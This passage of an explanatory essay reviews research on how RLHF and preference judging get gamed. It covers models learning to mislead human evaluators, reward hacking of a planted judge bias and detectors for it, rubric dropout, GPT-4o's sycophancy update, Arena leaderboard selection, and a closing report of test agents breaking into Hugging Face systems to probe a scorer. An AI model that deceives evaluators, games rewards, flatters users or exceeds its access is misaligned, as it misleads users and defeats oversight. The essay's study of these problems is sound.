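3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these verdicts. It gives every answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).
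4. Developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is 73 percent if A scores one point higher and 88 percent if A scores two points higher.

Asking a person to judge every answer would be too expensive, so the language model trains mostly on the reward model's scores. The people judging never have to explain their standards. If they tend to prefer confident answers, the reward model will probably score confident answers highly, and the language model will learn to write them.

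Training can then go wrong in two ways. First, the language model may learn to write answers that satisfy the reward model but that people would reject. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a reward model trained on upvotes from the website StackExchange. A language model trained on its scores wrote long answers of reduced quality. Developers can often catch this problem by reading a few answers. Second, the language model may learn to write wrong answers that persuade people, which developers can't catch that way. Only the second problem counts against human judgment, because the first can come from flaws in the reward model that the people it imitates don't share.

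In a well-known 2017 experiment, researchers trained simulated robots on people's comparisons of short video clips. One robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people who watched the clips approved of this trick even though they had not thought of it themselves.

### Wrong answers that people accepted more often

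Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches language models to fool people. In their reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In their programming task, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Both tasks have known solutions, but the main training runs did not check reading answers against them and scored programs on only a small part of the available tests.

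People then judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions for each task. The 35 reading evaluators were native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and they had three minutes per question. The 10 programming evaluators were students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and the researchers did not tell them which version of the model they were judging.

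The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest of the tests that came with each problem.

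| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved of the outputs more after training, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The false positive rate (the last column) rose by about 24 points on reading questions and 18 on programs. This rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the increase. With one of the reading reward models, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

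The evaluators took as much care after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Still, between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes with the trained model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

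The original reading model also invented evidence, but some of that evidence was nonsense, and some of the model's arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test that an evaluator wrote, although the model had not been trained on those tests.

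The programming reward also shows how predictable the evaluators were. Its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, while two evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other. The reward, a rule that fits in one sentence, therefore predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator did. True correctness predicted the verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49. The evaluators judged holistically and could look for any kind of flaw, but that freedom does little to prevent gaming when judges don't have time to use it. In ten minutes, most of them did much the same thing, and a program that survived a couple of simple tests had a good chance of approval.

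### The reanalysis

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this study and found problems in its code, which they describe in their 2026 reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they repeated the original training for the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98 percent of questions, which would be unexpected if it had read the passage.

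This probably happened because the model saw very little of each passage. The code cut passages down to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to determine the answer. If the model answered the other 13 percent or so correctly and guessed the rest, it would be right about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for pure guessing, so training could hardly have improved its accuracy, whatever the reward.

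The reward models had no access to the passage. They scored an answer from the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Because neither model could find the truth, training could improve little besides persuasion.

For the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task, Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, replaced the original language model with a newer one that could handle long texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original setup. The reward also rose, this time because the answers were better.

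The newer model complicates this comparison. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet they still saw no reward hacking. Missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, although they say in their summary that it does. Their definition of reward hacking is also strict, because it requires accuracy to fall as the reward rises. Wen and colleagues mainly found that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. A model whose reward rises while it keeps guessing would match that finding without meeting Chandna and colleagues' definition.

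Wen's team replied that they had limited the information by design. They said that people often lack the time to check an answer against a long document, and that the judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues objected that those judges had other information, and that the original paper never mentions the restrictions. Wen's team also argued that shortened inputs are common outside the largest AI companies. They still described the deception as unintended, but accepted that people might disagree about what counts as unintended.

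The first of these replies has some merit. The retired head teacher doesn't check annual reports against school records, and many managers assess work they have no time to verify. But a judge's lack of time doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer the question. In most workplaces, employees can find out the truth if they make the effort, and the corrected experiment suggests that when a model can also do so, training may move it toward the truth first.

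In their reanalysis, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody has shown that the evaluators' mistakes differed from what Wen and colleagues reported. They also did not retrain the programming model. The code had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have taught the model to write dense code for reasons unrelated to the evaluators. Chandna and colleagues said they would still be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect on programs.

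They also accept the general claim that optimizing for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products that learned from their users' reactions. But they doubt that the 2024 experiment shows how often it happens when developers train on verdicts from paid evaluators.

### A bias planted in the judge

It is hard to tell gaming from a faulty setup when nobody knows the judge's biases in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by choosing the bias themselves. An AI judge scored each response against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that prompt. A second AI judge checked whether the response had some irrelevant feature, and the training score was

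clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not).

This is the earlier formula V = Q + bf + e with a known b, except that the clean score is only an AI judge's estimate of quality. The bias was large, since the feature alone added 0.5 to the score and the researchers counted a task as completed if its clean score was above 0.5.

They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions, with four biases. The model received only the total score. The table gives the training step at which gaming began, defined as the point when the total score had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among the top-scoring responses.

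| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction-following | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | 116 | 91 |
| Blessings or polite closing phrases | Not exploited | 68 |
| Praise for its own response | 478 | 460 |
| A set three-part structure | 301 | Not exploited |

The model found the bias in six of the eight settings, though it took about seven times as many steps in the slowest as in the fastest. Wang and colleagues traced this difference to how the biased feature was related to good work early in training. Good medical responses were about as likely as bad ones to end with a polite phrase, so the model could add one without losing anything. Responses containing self-praise were less likely than others to complete the task, which at first slowed the model's adoption of self-praise. In both domains, the order in which the model discovered the biases exactly matches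 the strength of this relation, but with only three biases per domain, the match could be due to chance.

In the two settings without gaming, Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare for the model to find by chance. An optimizer that learns by trial and error can't be rewarded for something it never tries. If one response in 100,000 has the feature, and training samples 50,000 responses, there is about a 61 percent chance that none of them earns the bonus. Rarity keeps such an optimizer from exploiting a judge's unusual biases for a while, but a person who thinks of the feature can try it immediately.

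Gaming the judge made the model perform worse on a medical benchmark. The model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the clean judge, and 36.1 after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether several AI detectors could work out when the gaming had started without being told about the bias. The detectors had the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the clean scores. The best one compared responses from early and late in training and identified all six cases, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors, which assessed a sample of responses from one step at a time, missed three. A polite closing phrase, for example, looks harmless in a single response and becomes suspicious only when nearly every response has one.

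### Dropping criteria at random

None of these judges was unpredictable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether randomness makes a judge harder to game. The researchers trained language models on medical and scientific questions, using an AI judge, GPT-4o mini, and rubrics that averaged nearly 30 criteria each. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a set of test questions. The stronger judge's grades were not used in training, and the results below cover only test questions that did not appear in the training data.

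With ordinary training, the two judges' scores on medical questions rose together for about 240 steps. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31 percent, while the training judge's kept rising and reached 72 percent. The gap between them grew from 29 to as much as 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. By then the responses consisted largely of repeated headings and lists of placeholders, which satisfied criteria about structure but had little content. A constant bias in the stronger judge can't explain these declines, because it would shift all its scores by the same amount, but a bias against the later responses in particular could.

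In the randomized version, the researchers randomly dropped about 30 or 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at every step and scored responses on the rest. The table shows the results for the largest model, with eight billion parameters, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical: stronger judge's score | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
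| Medical: gap between judges | 40.3 points | 38.7 points | 38.4 points |
| Science: stronger judge's score | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science: gap between judges | 37.2 points | 29.9 points | 29.5 points |

Randomly dropping criteria during training ("dropout") slowed the gaming but did not stop it. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge still fell 16 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points under ordinary training. The peaks were nearly the same with and without dropout. On medical questions, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have produced a slightly better model than using dropout and continuing to train, but finding the peak requires the stronger judge, whose prices are 20 times as high.

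The medical gains are also small compared with the variation between training runs. Yang and colleagues trained most versions once, but they trained the four-billion-parameter model twice on medical questions with half the criteria dropped. With the stronger judge, the two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1 percent, while ordinary training averaged 23.2 percent. The 7-point gain on science questions is harder to attribute to chance, and dropout helped there at all three model sizes.

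According to the earlier argument about risk-neutral learners, none of this should have happened, since random criteria should act just like their average. Every criterion has the same chance of surviving, so dropping some at random leaves their average relative weights unchanged. Yang and colleagues agree about the average. If a response leads the others by δ on a criterion with weight w, and each criterion is independently dropped with probability f, the expected total lead is just 1 − f times what it would be under the full rubric. But its variance is

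f(1 − f) × the sum of w²δ² over all criteria.

Suppose one response leads by 4 points on a single heavily weighted criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If half of the criteria are dropped at random, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first response's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Tricks tend to resemble the first response. For example, a tidy list of bullet points satisfies "well-organized" and little else. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra noise slows the learning of such tricks, though they call this an intuition and don't claim to have established it.

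Another possible explanation is that the training method does not simply maximize average reward. It compares 16 responses to the same prompt and divides the differences in their scores by the scores' standard deviation. Suppose there were only two responses and ten equally weighted criteria, with five dropped at random. After the division, any lead counts the same, however small. A response that leads on a single criterion wins half as often as it would under the full rubric, because that criterion is missing half the time. A response that leads on five criteria loses its advantage only if all five are missing, which happens once in 252 draws. Dropout therefore halves the reward for gaming a single criterion but hardly affects the reward for broad improvement. With 16 varied responses the effect would probably be much weaker, and nobody has tested whether it explains the results.

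The results therefore don't fit the simple prediction, but they don't refute the reasoning behind it, because the system being trained wasn't quite the kind of learner the argument is about. They suggest that well-designed randomness can help somewhat against an AI optimizer, though the coin toss between pay formulas would not have helped.

The way criteria are dropped matters, though. At each step, Yang and colleagues scored all 16 responses to a prompt on the same criteria. They point out that comparing responses scored on different criteria would be meaningless, and a human reader who marks one report severely and the next kindly creates roughly this problem. When the researchers dropped 60 percent of the criteria, medical results fell below those of ordinary training, perhaps because too few criteria were left to represent good work. And if a rubric includes several versions of the same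 criterion, dropping one leaves the others to reward the same trick. Dropping similarly worded criteria together mostly worked better, but in the repeated medical runs it did better in one pair and worse in the other.

### Judges who defend the wrong choice

The randomized judges were AI systems with written criteria. People who provide feedback for RLHF usually just pick the response they prefer, and developers treat that choice as a sign of a stable preference. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well people keep track of such choices.

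The method comes from research on choice blindness. In a 2005 study, psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Wu had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of each person's pairs, Wu used the next page to show them the response they had rejected, tell them they had selected it, and ask why it was better.

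People reported 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent. One participant had chosen a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

People may have noticed some of the swaps they didn't report. In about a third of the 200 cases, the explanation fitted the response the person had originally chosen, which suggests they remembered their reasons or hadn't read the new page closely. In 21 percent it fitted the swapped response, and most of the rest were too vague to tell. AI raters did the initial coding of these explanations. Overall, 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, some of them only in a questionnaire afterward. The page showed only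 one response, whereas professional annotators can often see both.

Wu concludes that preferences in RLHF depend partly on how researchers ask for them. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it tested whether people notice a false record of their choice, not whether they would make the same choice again. Wu leaves that second question to future work. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing verdicts only 56 percent of the time, so many of the pairs may have been so close that people didn't care which one they had picked.

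The finding tells us more about judges' explanations. If a judge can give a sensible reason for a verdict she never reached, her reasons are weak evidence of what produced her actual verdicts. An organization worried about its judges' biases therefore can't rely on asking them to justify their verdicts and looking for bad reasons. The retired head teacher might sincerely say that she values clear evidence of progress, while her marks go up for struggling pupils. Tacit standards are worse than secret ones in this respect, because even an honest judge can't help anyone find her bias, which can be found only by examining her verdicts.

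Unreliable verdicts don't hide a preference very well either. Wu swapped the labels on some of HH-RLHF's pairs at random and trained reward models on the result. With 10 percent of labels swapped, accuracy on unaltered pairs dropped by less than a percentage point, and with 30 percent swapped it dropped by only 4.5 points. Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If people prefer one response to another 80 percent of the time, then after someone swaps a fifth of the labels, the preferred response still wins

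0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent

of comparisons. A learner with enough pairs will still rank it first. Swapping did make the reward models less sure of themselves, and in one of them the typical difference in scores halved once about 16 percent of labels were wrong.

With half of the labels swapped, the verdicts contained no information, and choosing the best of up to 64 responses by the reward model's score worked no better than choosing at random. The chosen responses' scores still rose as the number of candidates grew. The reward model also tended to score longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score. That tendency can't have come from people's preferences, because the swaps had erased them from the labels. A judge who becomes erratic in order to be unpredictable may therefore produce a reward model with biases of its own, and optimization will then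 favor responses that fit those biases.

### Changing the judge's mind

An optimizer that can change a judge's mind may not need to find out what she already likes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in total. In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

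To give the human side every advantage they could, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the policies, paid them to research the issues beforehand, and also paid them based on how persuasive they were. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, random members of the public moved people by 4.7 points on average, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 7.2, and the elite debaters by 8.3. AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did.

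In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching. During the coaching, they could read their old conversations, see how much each one had changed the other person's opinion, and ask what the AI system would have written at any point. Afterward they wrote longer messages and made about 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but they were only 1 point more persuasive, a gain that may be due to chance. The AI system was still about 4 points more persuasive than they were.

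This apparently poor result for people who study their judges' verdicts fits the earlier arithmetic. Each debater had only about 20 earlier conversations to learn from, each with a different person, so we would expect slow progress. The AI system had a head start because its instructions told it to provide a lot of information, a strategy that researchers had identified in previous experiments with other people.

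When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI system to human speed and length, its lead disappeared. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With replies of about 51 words that took 92 seconds, it matched the coached debaters. Much of its advantage apparently came from how much information it could present, although giving people more true and relevant information is not in itself gaming.

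These attitudes have no correct answer, so changing one's mind about them is not necessarily a mistake, but evaluators in RLHF are often supposed to recognize whether an answer is right. They can also read an answer without replying, which may make them harder or easier to persuade than someone in a conversation. The final experiment measured donations rather than opinions, and AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

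The limit on length and speed is probably the most useful of these findings for anyone designing a system of judgment. Coaching the humans to compete with the AI system had little effect, and the AI system had an advantage with almost every group of people the researchers examined. Capping its replies did work, and the cap is an explicit rule that the AI system's developers could know in full and still not get around by writing more.

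## Deployed AI systems trained and ranked by public preference

In experiments, researchers can check approval against known answers or a stronger judge. A company that trains a product on its users' reactions usually has neither, so it may discover only after release that approval no longer reflects quality. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT.

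### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update discussed in that post added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

A thumbs-up rates a response as a whole. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the update, reported 500 million users a week, too many for anyone to have described all their tastes in advance. Training still produced behavior that many of them liked. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous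 version the next day.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, but suppose the main signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering response and the thumbs ratings add 0.5. If the ratings have a tenth of the total weight, the response loses 0.22 points. If they have four tenths, it gains 0.02, and training starts to favor flattery. The first account also said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users can rate advice within seconds of reading it, long before they find out whether it was good.

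The company had tested the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Test before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

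The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had been trained on. The expert testers came closest to identifying it, but they worried more about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good results from the other evaluations. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

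This case offers evidence for both sides of the argument. Training exploited users' uncodified judgments, but expert testers' uncodified impressions picked up a problem that OpenAI's metrics had missed. The testers could respond to anything they noticed, while most users judged one response at a time. OpenAI also describes the testers as a check before release, not as a source of rewards. If it had trained the model on their impressions too, those impressions might have become less useful as a check.

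The evidence in the testers' favor is thin, however, because we know about their doubts only from an update that went wrong. If testers felt uneasy about 80 percent of bad updates and 30 percent of good ones, and one update in ten were bad, then only about 23 percent of the updates that made them uneasy would be bad. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, and a record of what testers said about each would help show how well their unease predicts a bad update.

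It is also hard to say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, since OpenAI changed several things at once. To find out, OpenAI would have to train two versions that differ only in that signal and have people compare them blind. Without such a comparison, the case shows that training partly on public approval can go wrong in a widely used product, but not how often.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. These changes would give more power to both explicit tests and expert judgment. OpenAI also planned an optional early testing phase for interested users and, according to its first account, was revising how it used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It published both accounts within days of the withdrawal, too early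 to report whether the changes worked.

### How training amplifies a slight preference

Even a slight preference for agreement among raters can produce a sycophantic model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes prompts in which a user reveals a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. The paper assumes an ideal form of RLHF that perfectly balances high rewards against staying close to the original model. Training then multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of optimization, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

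Suppose the original model agrees with the false belief 20 percent of the time, and raters who compare an agreeing response with a correcting one prefer the agreeing one 55 percent of the time. A reward model fitted to these verdicts scores agreement about 0.2 points higher. If the responses have no other differences in reward, the odds of agreement after training are

0.25 × e^(0.2β).

| Strength of optimization (β) | Share of responses that agree |
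|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The raters are almost indifferent in every row, and only the strength of optimization changes. The result also depends on how often the original model agreed. If it agreed only 1 percent of the time, a β of 10 would raise this to about 7 percent.

In general, agreement becomes more common when the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones, where r is a response's reward and β is the strength of optimization. Under weak optimization, the group with the higher average reward becomes more common. Under strong optimization, a few responses with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh the rest and reverse this result.

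Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than correcting ones. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing responses win 60 percent of their comparisons with correcting ones, but the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1 percent. Agreement wins 54 percent of all comparisons, but the tenth response's reward is so low that the average reward for agreement is about 0.09 points below that for correction. Weak optimization would therefore make the model slightly less sycophantic.

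Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions and added such a belief, for example a wrong answer that the user tentatively suggests, then had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy, and the effect grew with the number of responses. On the other prompts, the same procedure reduced it.

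So on most prompts these reward models scored truthful answers higher, and optimizing for those scores helped. This fits the experiments in which training first improved a model's answers and only later taught it to exploit the judge. The 30 to 40 percent figure may not apply to ordinary conversations, though, because the test prompts had known answers and the researchers instructed the model to agree or disagree.

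Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses. An independent rater may spot the user's mistake, but a user who believes something false will tend to see agreement as correct. They have not tested this, but the conjecture would apply to thumbs ratings in ChatGPT, which come from the users who wrote the prompts. Users also often state their opinions in the prompt, whereas the employee in the yes-men model had to infer his boss's opinion from hints.

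As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the example with the table, a penalty of 0.2 would keep agreement at 20 percent no matter how strong the optimization is. They prove that the right penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing any increase in sycophancy, but they leave testing it to future work. Applying the penalty requires a program that can detect agreement, which is difficult when a response endorses a belief only through selective framing. Training might then produce responses that agree in ways the program misses.

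### A leaderboard based on visitors' votes

Companies can also target public preference when choosing which model to release. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor enters any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to calculate a score for each model, with the same kind of formula that reward models use. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests. By May 2026, Arena had collected more than five million votes.

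The site publishes how it calculates scores, but voters have no rule for what counts as a good answer. They also choose their own questions, so a company can't simply memorize an answer key.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies had tested several unreleased versions of a model under disguised names, and that the public saw only the score of the version the company released. Meta tested 27 such versions (43 including the site's separate vision leaderboard) in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google tested 10 between January and March. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, an AI company whose models the site ranks.

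### Why the best of 27 scores too high

A company can raise its score this way without knowing anything about the voters. Suppose it submits 27 identical copies of a model, and each gets 1,000 votes against equally good opponents. Each score has a standard error of about 11 points. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be 2.0 standard errors, or about 22 points, above the true value.

In a small test, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

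Arena's stronger reply was that this advantage fades as new votes arrive after release. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation used for the 27 copies gives about 14 points for that case, so the estimate is reasonable. Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggest much larger gains, but the reported figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20 variants. As Arena noted, the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose.

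New votes don't remove the whole advantage if the variants really differ. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points, with half the variance coming from answer quality and half from a style that voters like regardless of quality. With 1,000 votes each, the top variant will lead the average one by about 37 points.

| Source of the top variant's lead | At selection | After many new votes |
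|---|---|---|
| Luck | 13 points | 0 |
| Better answers | 12 points | 12 points |
| Style that voters like | 12 points | 12 points |

Arena wrote that any substantial gain has to come from real improvements to the model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. In the example, the lasting gain is 24 points, but only half of it comes from better answers. Arena's first claim is correct only if whatever voters prefer counts as an improvement.

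Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which had done well in the company's own tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Luck, style and quality may all have contributed to the gap, but the scores don't show how much.

The researchers and the operators also disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy that favored a few companies. Arena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. Equal access would make the contest fairer without making the scores more accurate. In an early response, the operators said they publish scores only for models that companies release. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this ignores the main problem, which is that a company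 can test dozens of models and release the one that scored best.

### Learning from the contests

Companies can also train on what visitors write. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data. They fine-tuned a small model on three mixtures of data. The version trained without data from the site won 23.5 percent of comparisons with a Meta model on difficult prompts from past visitors, while the version that got 70 percent of its training data from the site won 49.9 percent. Their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were almost the same (66.5 and 65.9 percent, respectively).

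Arena objected that the experiment used an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 prompts, not live voters. The better results might also reflect useful practice on the kinds of questions visitors ask. Still, visitors' prompts are somewhat predictable, even though they can ask anything. About 7 percent of the prompts that Cohere received through the site in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

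### The Llama 4 model that voters saw

In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had not released to the public reached second place on the leaderboard. Willison (2025) quotes the operators' statement that Meta should have made clear that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference". The released version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Many models had similar scores, so the difference in quality may be smaller than 30 places suggests.

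The operators published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the customized version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When the site adjusted its scores for length and formatting, the model fell only from second place to fifth. Those features don't seem to explain most of its lead over the released version. The rest could come from a more appealing tone, better answers or both.

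Arena later measured how voters responded to tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. After the site also adjusted for tone and emojis, the customized Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Anthropic's more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Arena cautions that these figures are observational, so the cheerful answers might also have been better in other ways. A fairer test would show voters two versions of the same answer that differ only in tone.

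This is the clearest example on the leaderboard of a company tailoring a model to human judgments made without written criteria. But we can't tell how much of its success was gaming, because the votes don't measure whether its answers were also more accurate.

### Changes to the leaderboard by 2026

The operators have dealt with some of these problems. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 treated a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model had received enough new votes after release, which should remove most of the luck. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* added a rule that companies letting the public try a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that it is identical to the model they will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it turns out to be different.

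The policy still lets companies test multiple variants privately and see the results, with no stated limit except the site's capacity. Companies can therefore still choose the variant whose style voters like best. Singh and colleagues had recommended a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and permanent publication of every score.

Arena also keeps finding new biases in its voters. In May 2026, its *Leaderboard Changelog* reported two biases in votes from a new kind of contest that interrupts an ordinary conversation. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The operators estimated both biases from the votes and adjusted the scores, but this method corrects only biases that someone thinks to look for.

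In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents that counts both votes and user behavior, such as whether users download the files an agent produces and how often they express disapproval. One of these explicit metrics measured how well a model responded to users' corrections but gave no credit for avoiding mistakes. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine could therefore outscore one that made a single mistake and failed to fix it. The explicit metric was flawed too, but Arena could see exactly what was wrong with it and changed the formula in September.

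### Agents that tried to learn how they were scored

Hiding a criterion may also give an optimizer a reason to look for it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. If METR is right, hiding the scorer did not stop the agents from targeting it. We can't tell whether secrecy made the break-in more likely without a comparable test in which agents could read the scoring rule.
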